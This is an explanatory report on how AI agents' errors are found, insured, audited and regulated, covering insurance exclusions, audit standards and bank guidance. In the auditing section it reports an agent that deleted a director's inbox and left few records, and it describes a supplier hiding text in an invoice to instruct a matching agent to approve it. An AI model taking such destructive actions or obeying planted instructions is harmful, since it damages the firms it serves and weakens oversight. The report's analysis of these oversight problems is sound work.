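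Lists also differ in what counts as an AI failure. The barrister Matthew Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) includes suspected and disputed cases among its 100 entries from UK courts and tribunals. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments and found at least 25 affected cases in England and Wales in 2026.

Axis Intelligence, which tracks language model failures, lists a Nebraska case in which a lawyer cited two nonexistent cases but denied using AI to write that part of the brief. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) notes that the court did not decide where the citations came from.

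The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, lists Amazon's outages in its incident monitor. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI-Assisted Code Changes Cause Major Outages at Amazon* (2026) attributes the outages to poor review of AI-generated code, which Amazon denies. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the security company Cyera, counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage with no attacker involved. Cyera sells protection against such damage, and its count doesn't show how often agents cause it.

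To estimate an error rate, someone has to check a known amount of work, whether or not anyone has complained. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audits 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and estimates that papers from 2025 alone contain 146,932 invented citations. That is 0.13% of all the references audited, but the rate for 2025 must be higher because the audit also covers earlier years. Preprint sites and journals caught only a fraction of the errors in their screening. References suit this kind of audit because a computer can check whether a publication exists.

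Mandatory reporting raises p, because firms must report the errors they know about, but it doesn't reveal errors that nobody has found. The US rail regulator's survey vehicles come closer to measuring a real error rate, because they record both the faults they find and the miles they cover. It's hard to find anything similar for consulting reports or refused insurance claims.

### How the delays compare

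The last three rows of the table come from claims, lending and inspection. The times run from the error, or from the start of the practice that caused it, until someone outside the team responsible raised it.

| Case | Checks in place | Who found it | Time | Cost and outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte's report for Australia | Internal review, not followed | An academic, through a journalist | 7 weeks | Refund of about A$97,000; corrected report |
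| KPMG's report on AI agents | Staff were supposed to verify sources | GPTZero and organizations named in the report | Up to 8 months | Report withdrawn |
| Air Canada's chatbot | Correct rule elsewhere on the website | A passenger | When he claimed the fare | About C$812 |
| Invented court citations | Lawyers' duty to check | Opponents and judges | Sometimes only after a ruling | Median payment of $3,000 for US lawyers |
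| Amazon's outages | Code review | Shoppers and staff | At once | Millions of lost orders reported; stricter reviews |
| Claims: Virtix's decision letters | Clinicians reviewed refusals | Medicare's administrators | Under 3 months | A warning; patients faced delays |
| Lending: Earnest's models and rules | Allegedly no test for disparate impact | Massachusetts attorney general | Up to 11 years | $2.5 million; disputed rules dropped |
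| Inspection: Hertz's damage charge | Allegedly no staff review before billing | A renter | When billed | $350 charge waived |

Errors were found quickly when they affected someone who could see them and had a reason to complain. A renter who gets a bill for a dent knows about it that day. Earnest's applicants had just as much reason to complain, but each of them saw only one decision, and the alleged bias was visible only across thousands of decisions. In other cases, the person who can see the error benefits from it, like a homeowner whose insurer pays too much, so the error may never be found.

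The table probably makes discovery look faster than it is, because it can include only errors that somebody has found, and businesses have not used AI agents for long. If half of an agent's errors take five years to find, that half could not appear in a 2026 table about agents that firms deployed in 2025.

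## What do insurers exclude, cover and demand?

A firm whose AI agent makes a costly mistake may ask its own insurer to pay. Most business policies neither expressly include nor exclude AI, which the industry calls "silent" AI cover. Such a policy may well pay for the mistake, but neither side can be sure until a claim tests the wording, and the insurer probably never charged for the risk.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* estimates that as of March 2026, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to agents was in silent cover, meaning policies that don't mention AI. Its first author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells insurance that names AI and so benefits if silent cover looks dangerous. But *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) also reports that most insurers' policies still didn't mention AI in September.

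### Which policy pays

Lockton Re (2026), part of the insurance broker Lockton, published *Ready or Not* (unrelated to the clinical study of the same name) with Armilla, which sells AI insurance. In one of the report's scenarios, a customer service chatbot makes incorrect warranty promises without having been hacked. Suppose the chatbot belongs to a heater shop and promises ten years of free repairs instead of two. Honoring the promises costs the shop $100,000, and it then checks its insurance policies.

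| Policy | What it usually covers | Why it might not pay |
|---|---|---|
| Professional liability (also called errors and omissions) | Mistakes in services or advice that a firm sells | The shop sells heaters, and many policies exclude promises made in contracts |
| General liability | Injuries, property damage and some other harms, such as defamation | The only loss is money |
| Cyber | Break-ins, data leaks and some system failures | Nobody broke in, and the chatbot was running normally |
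| Directors' and officers' liability | Claims against a company's leaders over how they ran it | Nobody has sued the directors |

A small change in the facts can change which policy applies. If the chatbot tells a customer that a gas heater is safe in a closed room and the customer is poisoned, the shop would claim on its general liability policy. If shareholders sue because the directors exaggerated how well the chatbot worked, the directors' policy may cover the suit. A company that handles claims for other businesses would use its professional liability policy if its agent wrongly refused some of those claims.

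The insurer Chubb tells its customers that many AI incidents will look like familiar claims, such as fraud or privacy breaches. The parties may still argue about who was at fault. Rosanes (2026) notes in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* that a business may blame the agent's developer, and the developer may answer that the business set up the agent badly or gave it too much access.

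### Verisk's exclusions

Insurers have begun to end the silence, often by excluding AI. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), a unit of the data company Verisk, writes the standard forms on which most US general liability insurers base their policies. In January 2026, it introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes them:

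- CG 40 47, the broadest, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation.
- CG 40 48 removes cover only for personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 removes cover for injury and damage from a firm's products or completed work.

The solar installer Wolf River Electric has sued Google for at least $110 million, alleging that AI-written search summaries made false claims about it. If a small publisher faced a similar suit, a CG 40 47 or CG 40 48 exclusion in its policy could leave it without cover.

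The forms apply to any loss "arising out of" generative AI. Their definition covers any system that has learned from data and can produce "content or responses", such as text, images or computer code (Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion*, 2025). An agent built on a language model clearly fits this definition, but a predictive model might not. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) gives the example of a badly calibrated vision system that passes an entire defective production run and causes thousands of identical claims. If the system's only output is "pass" or "fail", a court might have to decide whether that counts as a response.

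Verisk's Joseph Lam, who helped write the forms, said that companies have used AI for decades but that several customers thought generative AI posed unique risks (The Insurer's *AI definitions a challenge for liability insurers' exclusions*, 2025). This suggests that Verisk did not intend to exclude older systems.

The exclusion may apply even if AI did only a small part of the work. For example, if a contractor uses AI for only one design decision on a job and that decision contributes to an accident, the exclusion could apply to the resulting claim.

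The wording also makes no exception for output that a person has checked, so a firm loses the same cover even if it reviews everything its agent produces. However, analysts in a webinar summarized in Big “I”'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* predicted that some insurers would restore cover for AI use that a firm discloses and can have audited. That would at least give firms a reason to keep records.

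### Berkley's broader exclusion

The ISO forms matter less for bad loan decisions and wrongly refused claims, because these usually cause financial losses that general liability policies don't cover. An exclusion in a professional liability policy would remove more of a business's protection against such errors.

The insurer W. R. Berkley has written an AI exclusion, which it calls "absolute", for professional, directors' and fiduciary liability policies. It bars claims arising from any actual or alleged use, deployment or development of AI, according to the legal blog Policyholder Pulse. Berkley's definition of AI begins with "any machine-based system" and seems broad enough to include the credit models that lenders have used for decades.

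Berkley's policy also excludes claims over a firm's AI policies and procedures, and over its failure to notice that someone else used AI to produce content. If a client sued a consulting firm for not checking its AI agent's work, the insurer could argue that the exclusion applied to the lack of checking as well as to the agent's error.

Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, compared insurers' public statements and filings with a list of 55 AI threats. They judged that Berkley's exclusion applied to 39 of the threats and Verisk's forms to three. These counts overstate the difference, because they include only threats that Verisk's wording directly captures, and the researchers expect it to apply to more in practice.

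### How many policies exclude AI

By July 31, 2026, insurers had made 4,078 state filings for generative AI exclusions, up from none in mid-2025, and 2,369 of these were in force (Rosanes, 2026, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*). By April, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway, AIG and W. R. Berkley had filed to use the ISO forms or similar forms of their own.

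These figures count filings, not policies. An insurer that files three forms in each of 40 states makes 120 filings even if it never adds an exclusion to a policy. Big "I", an association of insurance agents, calls a filed form a "back-pocket tool" that an insurer may use only for risky customers. The title of Rosanes's *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (2026) therefore goes further than the filings can show. (CGL stands for commercial general liability.)

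Nobody seems to have published the share of policies that contain one of these exclusions. Lam said in July that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting the forms. *What construction companies should know*, by the broker Gallagher, describes CG 40 47 as "beginning to appear" on policies. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that by November the exclusions were spreading through both general and professional liability insurance.

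Regulators have rarely rejected AI exclusions. They approved more than 41% of filings from the first four months of 2026 and rejected less than 1%, according to the webinar. Their reasons for rejecting exclusions included overly broad wording and missing definitions.

Alana McMullin, a lawyer who works on insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal in July that no leading case yet showed how courts would interpret the exclusions. US courts usually read an unclear exclusion in the customer's favor, but many also read "arising out of" broadly, so the result is hard to predict. John Doyle, chief executive of the broker Marsh, warned that a broad AI exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

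### Insurance that names AI

Affirmative cover is insurance that expressly names AI failure as a loss it will pay for. Leung and colleagues list 14 such products. They worked mainly from advertising and other public materials because insurers generally don't publish the contracts, so the list shows only what insurers say they cover, which may differ from what they would pay.

The oldest of these products is Munich Re's aiSure, which has operated since 2018. The company that sells an AI system guarantees its performance to customers, and Munich Re backs the guarantee. aiSure is best known for covering drift, the loss of accuracy when real cases stop resembling the ones a model learned from.

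A guarantee like this works only if somebody can measure the agent's performance. Suppose a seller guarantees that its agent gets no more than 3% of claims wrong, and the two sides agree to check 300 random claims each quarter and treat 15 or more errors as a breach. An agent that still gets 3% wrong would fail this test about 4% of the time by chance, while one that had slipped to 6% would fail about 80% of the time. The two sides can't run the test if nobody can tell which claims are wrong.

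Armilla launched its AI liability policy in April 2025 with backing from insurers at Lloyd's of London, a marketplace where insurers share large risks. The policy covers liability for model errors such as hallucinations (false statements that a model invents). Armilla raised its limit to $25 million in January 2026. It also sells a warranty that AI vendors can offer their customers.

AIUC offers up to $50 million in cover for losses caused by agents, and it has the clearest published condition. It ties its cover to an audit against AIUC-1, a risk and safety framework that it created and that Fortune (2025) describes as central to its approach. The audits are independent, according to VentureBeat's *Former Anthropic exec raises $15M to insure AI agents*.

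Several others have entered the market. Testudo, also backed by Lloyd's insurers, began selling AI liability cover in January 2026. HSB, a Munich Re company, launched a policy for small businesses in March. Apollo, another Lloyd's insurer, covers autonomous systems and in March announced a program with Marsh for self-driving cars at Uber.

Armilla, AIUC and Testudo are managing general agents, which means they design and sell policies while other insurers typically carry most of the risk. This complicates the argument in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that insurers have better incentives than auditors because insurers pay when their judgment is wrong. A managing general agent that earns a commission on each sale may lose little by approving a careless customer, unless its contract makes it share the losses.

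Since the contracts are mostly private, it is also hard to tell what happens to the cover when a supplier updates the model. An audit describes the version the auditor examined, so a buyer needs to know whether the policy covers the next version automatically, whether they have to report the change, and whether they must repeat the tests first.

### Setting a price

To price a policy, an insurer estimates how often customers will claim and how much each claim will cost, but it has little claims history for agents. If an insurer covers 300 firms for a year without a claim, the rule of three puts the upper limit for the annual chance of a claim at about 1%. With an average claim of $2 million, the expected annual cost of a policy could be anything from almost nothing to $20,000. By the time the insurer has a longer record, most of it will be about agents that its customers no longer use.

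AIUC found that from 2023 to 2025, recorded incidents with leading AI models roughly doubled each year, while use grew by about 350% a year (a factor of 4.5). Incidents per unit of use therefore fell by about 80% in two years ((2/4.5)² ≈ 0.2). AIUC considers the data too noisy for strong conclusions, and public incident lists omit errors that nobody finds. The largest losses also seem to be growing, because firms give AI more important work. The total cost of incidents could therefore rise even as their rate falls.

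Insurers also have trouble telling careful customers from careless ones. Suppose one firm checks its agent's work and has expected losses of $10,000 a year, while another doesn't check and has expected losses of $50,000. An insurer that can't tell them apart might charge each $30,000. The careful firm would probably decline, and the insurer would lose $20,000 a year on the other. Insurers usually address this problem, called adverse selection, by finding out more about customers before setting the price.

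Insurers have often relied on annual questionnaires that firms answer in good faith, but these may not help when a firm can't check its agent's work and so doesn't know how often the agent is wrong. In one survey, nearly half of the respondents from Lloyd's thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In a Deloitte survey, only one business in five reported having a mature way to govern autonomous agents. The two surveys didn't cover the same firms, but the gap suggests some insurers are too trusting.

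*Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends that insurers test agents or require tests, including deliberate attempts to make the agents fail. It also recommends repeating the tests while the policy runs. An insurer can use the same test for hundreds of customers and see which safeguards go with fewer claims. But it still has to wait for feedback, and like a lender, it can't learn how the applicants it refused would have turned out.

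Some insurers already ask for evidence on narrower risks. According to Leung and colleagues, insurers that cover employers against discrimination claims have begun to demand documents showing how a firm controls bias.

Insurers' questions about human review may become less useful. Lockton warned in November that autonomous transactions could lead insurers to change how they assess and price risks as human safeguards become less effective (Snape, 2026, *AI agents are moving faster than human oversight*). For example, two firms could truthfully tell an insurer that a manager checks all payments at the end of each eight-hour day. A clerk making 20 payments an hour at one firm could repeat a mistake 160 times before the check, while an agent making 600 an hour at the other could repeat it 4,800 times.

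### One fault, many policyholders

Insurance works best when losses are independent, because the premiums of customers who have a good year can then cover the claims of those who have a bad one. Losses from AI are less independent because many firms depend on the same models. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, three suppliers account for more than 80% of deployments.

Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, each with a 1% chance per year of a $1 million claim. It will pay $10 million a year on average. If the claims are independent, $20 million will be enough to cover them in all but about one year in 600.

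Now suppose the customers are divided evenly among three models. Each model has a 1% chance per year of a fault that causes a claim from every firm using it. The average cost per year is still $10 million, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and at least $333 million in about three years out of 100. It would need far more money in reserve to sell the same cover, and the cost of holding that money would raise premiums.

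In practice, a fault would rarely affect every customer, because firms give agents different instructions and tasks. But the insurer doesn't know how much protection those differences provide. Leung and colleagues report that Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a very large loss at one company, but could not readily price a supplier's mistake that affects many customers at once. They found no public product that covers such losses across the market.

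*Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends that insurers exclude failures of upstream model suppliers for now. A firm with affirmative cover for its agent could therefore still be uninsured against a faulty update to the underlying model. To apply the exclusion, the insurer would have to establish whether the model or the firm's own instructions caused the error, which can be difficult. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* describes an agent that deleted the inbox of a director at Meta and left so few records that it was hard to reconstruct what it had done and why.

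### Would insurance make firms check?

Supporters of AI insurance expect it to make firms more careful, as insurance did with earlier technologies. Insurers sent inspectors and safety engineers into factories with boilers and heavy machinery. In 1894 they helped found Underwriters Laboratories to test electrical equipment for fire risk. Insurers came to use its mark to decide whether to cover a product, and governments later wrote the mark into law.

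*Underwriting the Agent Economy* also cites anesthesia. Malpractice insurers and anesthesiologists pooled claims data and worked out safer practices, and insurers cut premiums by 15% to 25% for doctors who adopted them. Anesthesia deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s, although other advances in medicine probably contributed.

In these cases, the harm was easy to see and somebody had to pay for it. US workplace injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945, after new laws had clarified employers' liability and required them to insure their workers. Harm from an AI agent can be harder to notice than a boiler explosion. A homeowner whose claim an agent wrongly refuses may never learn of the mistake. Test results may also go out of date sooner, because the model behind an agent may change within months, while a toaster that passes a fire test keeps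 the same design.

The invented claims department handles 100,000 claims a year, and errors that come back to it cost $4.50 per claim, or $450,000 a year. If it buys insurance against those errors, the premium has to cover about $450,000. Full human review would prevent all of these losses but cost $1.5 million, so no insurer would offer a large enough discount to pay for it. The claimants' remaining losses, which average $27 per claim, don't affect the premium.

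An insurer that would never pay for full review might still demand a cheaper check. Reviewing a random sample of 3,000 claims costs $45,000. If the sample exposes a repeated mistake that causes a fifth of the errors, correcting it saves the insurer $90,000 a year and spares 600 claimants a wrong decision. The insurer would require more checking only if courts or regulators made the firm pay for more of the harm.

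Insurance can also make a firm less careful. If the policy pays for every error and the insurer never asks how work is checked, the firm saves nothing by finding mistakes. Insurers can limit this problem, known as moral hazard, by making customers pay part of each loss or by charging more after a claim.

Critics argue that exclusions hand the risk back to firms and their customers. That could be useful, because a firm that must pay for its agent's mistakes has more reason to look for them. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* cites a survey in which about 60% of business leaders said they had intentionally slowed their use of AI because of possible errors.

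But an exclusion can't make a firm more careful if the firm hasn't noticed it. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) reports Erin Kenneally's claim that most companies haven't bought AI insurance and many have lost cover without knowing it. Her company plans to sell insurers evidence about AI risks. Exclusions also leave customers with less protection. If a small firm's agent causes $5 million of harm and the firm has $200,000 and no insurance, the people harmed will get little even if they win in court.

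The law firm Haynes Boone advises insurance customers that AI exclusions may be negotiable, and McMullin expects some insurers to avoid broad exclusions because they would make policies harder to sell. Large customers probably have the most to gain from negotiating, since an insurer has more reason to rewrite a policy for them than for a small business.

In a 2026 Gallagher survey, one in five insurance professionals said their customers had already suffered losses linked to AI. However, publicly documented payouts under the new AI policies are hard to find, as are comparisons of error rates between firms with and without this insurance.

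## What do auditors ask for as evidence?

An insurer that doubts a firm's AI agent can charge more for the policy, but an auditor has to decide whether there is enough evidence to sign an opinion. Three kinds of professional, each with a different job, may ask a firm for evidence about its agents.

An external auditor gives an opinion on a company's accounts and, at many listed US companies, on the controls that keep those accounts accurate. An internal auditor works for the company and reports to its board on how well it manages its risks, including some that never affect the accounts. An assessor of AI systems checks a system, or how a firm manages its systems, against a published standard and may issue a certificate. All of this work is called assurance, which means an independent, evidence-based opinion that a system or control works as claimed.

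An external auditor can approve the accounts of a company whose agent treats customers badly. In the hypothetical claims department, 2,700 people a year each lose $1,000, for a total of $2.7 million. If the auditor thinks only errors above $5 million would mislead investors, these losses alone would not prevent approval, even if the insurer should have recorded all of them as debts. An internal auditor is freer to sample refused claims and check whether the refusals were right.

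### Tests for machines and tests for people

A control is a step that prevents or catches errors, such as comparing an invoice with the order before paying it. Auditors usually test a control less when a machine performs it. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board regulates the auditors of US public companies. Under its *AS 2201*, auditors can generally expect an automated control to be lower risk than one that depends on a person, provided the company's general IT controls work. ISA (UK) 330, a standard published by the UK's Financial Reporting Council, gives the reason as the "inherent consistency of IT processing".

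An auditor may therefore test one invoice of each kind and then check that nobody has changed the program. If the program stays the same, AS 2201 lets the auditor rely on the old test in later years, which is called benchmarking. The UK standard requires a new test at least every third year.

People don't always perform a control the same way, so auditors test a sample of their work from across the period. For a control that staff perform many times a day, auditors commonly test about 25 cases. If they find no errors in those 25, the failure rate is probably below about 12%, by the rule of three. Auditors can accept such a loose limit because they also test the figures in the accounts directly.

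Neither approach suits an AI agent. It is automated, but it may treat the same invoice differently the second time, so one successful test proves little. Benchmarking works best for a stable program, and AS 2201 gives the example of purchased software that the customer can't modify. With an agent, the supplier may keep changing the model.

A sample also goes out of date when the model changes. Under ISA (UK) 330, if a company used substantially different controls at different times of the year, the auditor considers each separately. An agent that ran on four model versions in a year might need four samples of 25, though whether a new version counts as a substantially different control is a matter of judgment.

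These passages don't mention AI, so auditors have to work out how they apply to agents. AS 2201 also lists the complexity of a control and the importance of the judgments it involves among the factors that affect risk. An auditor could therefore reasonably treat an agent that makes difficult judgments as high risk, even though it is automated, and ask for more evidence. Under the standard, finding no errors in the accounts isn't enough to conclude that a control works.

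### An agent that matches invoices

Suppose a manufacturer receives 60,000 invoices a year. An agent compares each one with the purchase order and the warehouse's delivery record, and approves it for payment if all three match. One supplier bills $4,000 for 100 drums of solvent. The warehouse received 90, and the supplier has promised by email to deliver the other ten next week. A rule-based system would block the invoice. The agent can read the email, so it might approve $4,000, approve $3,600 or ask a person.

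AS 2201 ranks the ways to test a control by how much evidence they usually provide. Asking staff about the control provides the least and is never enough alone. Watching the control in use provides more, inspecting documents provides more still, and performing the control again provides the most.

With an agent, performing the control again could mean matching a sample of invoices by hand to check whether the agent was right, or running the agent again on the same invoices to check whether it is consistent. Suppose the agent wrongly approves full payment for a short delivery one time in five. A single test of such an invoice has an 80% chance of missing the problem, while ten runs have an 89% chance of exposing it. The auditor would need to use a copy of the agent that can't send payments.

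But running the agent in January shows only how the January version behaves, so the auditor needs records from March to find out what happened then.

| Evidence | What the auditor would look for |
|---|---|
| Logs | The documents the agent read, the tools it used, its decision and the model version, for every invoice |
| Re-performed cases | Invoices that a person has matched independently, including short deliveries and duplicates |
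| Access rights | Whether the agent can change a supplier's bank details, create orders or release money |
| Version history | The date of each change to the model, instructions or payment limits, who approved it and how they tested it |
| Separation of duties | Whether different people or systems order the goods, confirm delivery and approve payment |

The logs have to be complete. If the company paid 60,000 invoices but has logs for only 58,700, the auditor needs to find out how it approved the other 1,300. The agent's written reasons may be as unreliable as those in the lending experiments, so its actions are better evidence.

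Companies separate duties so that one dishonest or careless employee can't both order goods and approve the payment. Splitting the jobs between two agents may not provide the same protection if both run on the same model, because a forged delivery note that fools one could fool the other. A dishonest supplier could also hide text in an invoice telling the agent to approve it. A random sample of invoices probably wouldn't include one like this, so the auditor would have to plant some to test the agent.

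If an outside supplier runs the agent, the auditor may be able to rely on a report from the supplier's own auditor. Under AS 2201, the report has to include tests of how well the controls worked, and the auditor has to consider what period it covers. A report whose period ends in September doesn't cover a model that the supplier introduced in November. The auditor is supposed to ask the audited company's managers about such changes, but they may not know about them.

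The manufacturer could make the audit easier by giving the agent less to decide. The agent could read the three documents, and a fixed rule could approve payment only if the quantities and prices agree. The auditor could then test the rule in the usual way and would need a sample only to check how accurately the agent reads. The manufacturer would lose some of the benefit of using the agent, since every late delivery would go back to a person.

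### What the standard-setters have said

By late 2026, the main standard-setters had published more about auditors' own AI tools than about how to test a client's agent. The PCAOB had no standard specifically on AI. Its latest technology amendments apply to audits of financial years beginning on or after December 15, 2025, and emphasize IT controls, according to a notice from the SEC, the US securities regulator. Svetlana Gadzhieva explains in an overview for CalCPA, a society of California accountants, that the amendments cover data analysis software in general and don't address AI specifically.

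PCAOB board member Christina Ho said in November 2025 that the regulator had fallen behind on technology and that audit firms needed clear principles for using AI (Bloomberg Law, *US Audit Board Member Urges Agency to Catch Up on AI Advances*, 2025). The board later received dozens of letters urging it to put AI near the top of its agenda (Bloomberg Law, *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks*, 2026). In June 2026 the PCAOB set up a process for firms to ask it for guidance (Hagy, *PCAOB sets up firm consultation process*, 2026).

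The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA) issued a practice aid in October that is more relevant to the invoice problem. It advises auditors to find out early how much a client relies on AI and to consider how AI differs from standard automation, according to Bacudo's *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors* (2026). The AICPA plans to add more detailed guidance on evaluating evidence when a client uses AI.

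The IAASB writes the international auditing standards on which the UK's are based. In August, the IAASB (2026) proposed changes to three of these international standards, including the one that covers tests of controls. The proposals include a new definition of audit evidence for "today's digital environment" (IAASB's *Proposed Revisions for Audit Evidence & Risk Response*). Comments are due by December 15, 2026, and the board aims to finish the revisions in the last quarter of 2027 (IAASB's *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027*, 2026).

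Internal auditors have their own body, the Institute of Internal Auditors. Its Global Internal Audit Standards took effect in January 2025.

| Text | Does it bind auditors? |
|---|---|
| PCAOB's AS 2201 and technology amendments | Yes, for audits of US public companies |
| FRC's ISA (UK) 330 | Yes, though the passage on consistent IT processing is explanatory |
| FRC's 2026 guidance on generative and agentic AI | No |
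| AICPA's practice aid | No |
| IAASB's proposed revisions | Not yet |
| Institute of Internal Auditors' standards | Yes, for internal auditors who claim to follow them |
| Institute of Internal Auditors' AI auditing framework | No |

### What a certificate shows

A company may also offer a certificate as evidence that it uses AI responsibly. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, which is a set of policies, responsibilities and procedures for tasks such as assessing risks, monitoring performance and correcting problems. A certificate shows that an assessor judged that the company's system met the standard.

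The certificate doesn't show that an agent's answers are right. The standard sets no maximum error rate, so an insurer could qualify while its agent gets 3% of claims wrong, as long as it has suitable procedures for managing that risk. The certificate also covers only the activities in its stated scope, which may leave out the agent a customer cares about. The procedures are still useful because a company that records its model versions and investigates complaints gives an auditor more to examine. A customer who wants to know the error rate needs the results of tests on the agent itself.

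The company that wants a certificate usually chooses and pays the assessor. Companies also pay their external auditors, but regulators inspect the auditors of listed companies, and investors may be able to sue them. AI assessors generally face less scrutiny. Since 2025, ISO/IEC 42006 has set requirements for bodies that certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001. Other kinds of AI assessment often have no equivalent standard. In its 2025 plan for the AI assurance market, the UK government named the quality of assessments, a shortage of skills and assessors' limited access to information as problems.

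Letting companies choose their assessor makes it easier for them to shop for a lenient one. Suppose each assessor has a 70% chance of failing a badly run system, and their decisions are independent. A company with such a system that tries three assessors has a 66% chance of passing at least once (1 − 0.7³ ≈ 0.66), and customers may never hear about the failed assessments.

Published studies in which several assessors independently examined the same AI agents are hard to find, so nobody can say how often assessors would agree. Even a high rate of agreement could be little better than chance. Suppose two assessors examine the same 40 agents and each fails four, but they have only one failed agent in common. They agree on 34 of the 40, or 85%. If each had failed four agents at random, they would still have agreed on about 33 on average.

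### Audit firms' own agents

Large audit firms, including PwC and Deloitte, are also adopting agents for tasks such as analyzing financial statements, according to Bloomberg Tax's *UK Watchdog Issues First Guidance on Generative AI in Audit* (2026). The current and potential uses listed in the FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance factsheet* include matching supporting documents to samples. An auditor's agent might therefore check invoices that a client's agent has already matched. If both agents make the same mistake, the auditor would wrongly count their agreement as evidence.

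In June 2025 the FRC reported that six of the largest UK audit firms did not formally measure how automated tools, including AI, affected the quality of their audits. The firms may have had good reasons to expect an improvement, but they couldn't show one without measuring it.

In March, the FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) recommended that firms test each tool for the job it will do, including on unusual cases, and consider retesting it after an update that materially changes its performance. It also suggested monitoring how a tool's performance affects audit quality, which would begin to fill the gap found in 2025. Firms don't have to follow this advice, but a binding UK standard requires them to have a system for managing quality. Published measurements of AI's effect on audit quality remain hard to find.

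The guidance allows for imperfect tools. In one of its examples, an agentic tool reads every sales contract and gives each a risk score, and auditors then test the contracts with high scores. Suppose 100 of a company's 5,000 contracts have a problem. A random sample of 50 would include one of them on average. If the tool flags 400 contracts, including 80 of the 100, a random sample of 50 from those 400 would include ten on average. The auditors would find far more problems even though the tool missed 20 of the 100, but they couldn't assume that the 4,600 unflagged contracts were all sound.

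In another example, a language model summarizes the minutes of board meetings, and the auditor still has to read the minutes. The example's fictional audit firm considered a more complex system that might need less review, but doubted that current models would be consistent enough. The guidance also suggests having one model review another's work, although Kohli found that models often make the same errors.

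Gadzhieva reports that inspectors found some US firms had used AI to look for suspicious accounting entries without recording how they set up the tool or dealt with false alarms. This breaks existing rules even if the tool's results were right, because nobody else can check the work. Gadzhieva also reports a PCAOB board member's concern that inspectors could demand so much paperwork about AI models that checking a sample by hand would be easier to defend.

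A new PCAOB standard on audit firms' quality control is due to take effect on December 15, 2026 (Hagy's *PCAOB shares Q&A on QC 1000*, 2026). In November, the IAASB published the first of four guides to managing the quality of AI tools (ISCA's *International News*). Written procedures help only if staff follow them, as Deloitte's report for the Australian government showed, although that was consulting work, not an audit.

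The largest accounting firms also have a commercial interest in how companies judge agents. They sell advice on deploying AI, and some sell assurance over AI systems. US rules generally bar a firm from designing or installing a financial information system for a company it audits. But a firm can deploy agents for one company and assess similar agents at another if it follows the independence rules for each job.

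This experience can make its assessors better, because people who have built an invoice agent know where such agents fail. It also gives the firm a reason to avoid strict tests that its own agents would fail. A client could reduce that risk by asking for the test cases and results as well as the opinion, so another assessor could repeat the work.

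## What do regulators require?

Regulators, unlike auditors, can order a firm to change how it uses an AI agent, but few have set binding rules on how to check an agent's work. The gap is clearest in US banking, where the federal guidance on checking a credit model doesn't cover an agent that does the same job.

### Validation, and what it leaves out

In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on how banks should test, approve and monitor the models they rely on, known as model risk management. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted the guidance in 2017. The guidance centered on validation, in which people who hadn't built the model checked that it worked as intended.

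Validation under the 2011 guidance had three parts. Validators examined the model's design and the evidence behind it, monitored whether it still suited the bank's customers and products, and compared its forecasts with what happened. For example, a model's forecasts might imply 40 defaults among 1,000 borrowers. If the model is accurate and defaults are independent, the actual number will usually be between 28 and 52, so 61 would suggest that the model underestimates defaults or that a recession has begun. The guidance also called for "effective challenge", which meant that validators needed enough expertise and authority to get a faulty model changed.

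The three agencies replaced this guidance on April 17, 2026. The new text (OCC Bulletin 2026-13 and Federal Reserve SR 26-2) keeps the main parts of validation but applies them more flexibly. Banks should generally validate a model before they first use it, with more rigor for complex and important models, according to *Bank Regulators Issue Updated Guidance on Use of Risk Management Models*. The agencies also narrowed the definition of a model, as the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes. They left out generative and agentic AI because these are "novel and rapidly evolving".

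The OCC expects the guidance to be most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets and says examiners won't criticize a bank for not following it. The agencies also withdrew a 1997 bulletin on how to examine credit scoring models. They said they planned to ask the public about banks' use of AI, including AI agents.

The guidance may now cover only part of a loan decision. Suppose an agent reads an applicant's bank statements, gets a score from a credit model, and refuses the loan if debt payments exceed 40% of income. The guidance covers the credit model but not the agent or the 40% limit, which is a fixed rule. If the agent counts a roommate's rent as income, the rule will use the wrong figure, and so will the credit model if income is one of its inputs. The bank could then make the wrong decision even if it had validated the model perfectly.

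### The OCC's framework for examiners

On November 4, 2026, the OCC published Bulletin 2026-54, a framework to help its examiners assess generative and agentic AI. It uses the term "super intelligence", or SI, for what most people call AI. A footnote defines the term to cover the technologies that US law previously called artificial intelligence, as well as their "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities", and cites an executive order from the fall. The framework therefore applies to ordinary chatbots and loan agents as well as systems that outperform people. The OCC says it prepared the document with the help of SI and that a human reviewed, edited and approved it.

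The framework has 16 components, which the OCC groups under six pillars. The last column applies them to a loan agent.

| Pillar | What an examiner considers | What this could mean for a loan agent |
|---|---|---|
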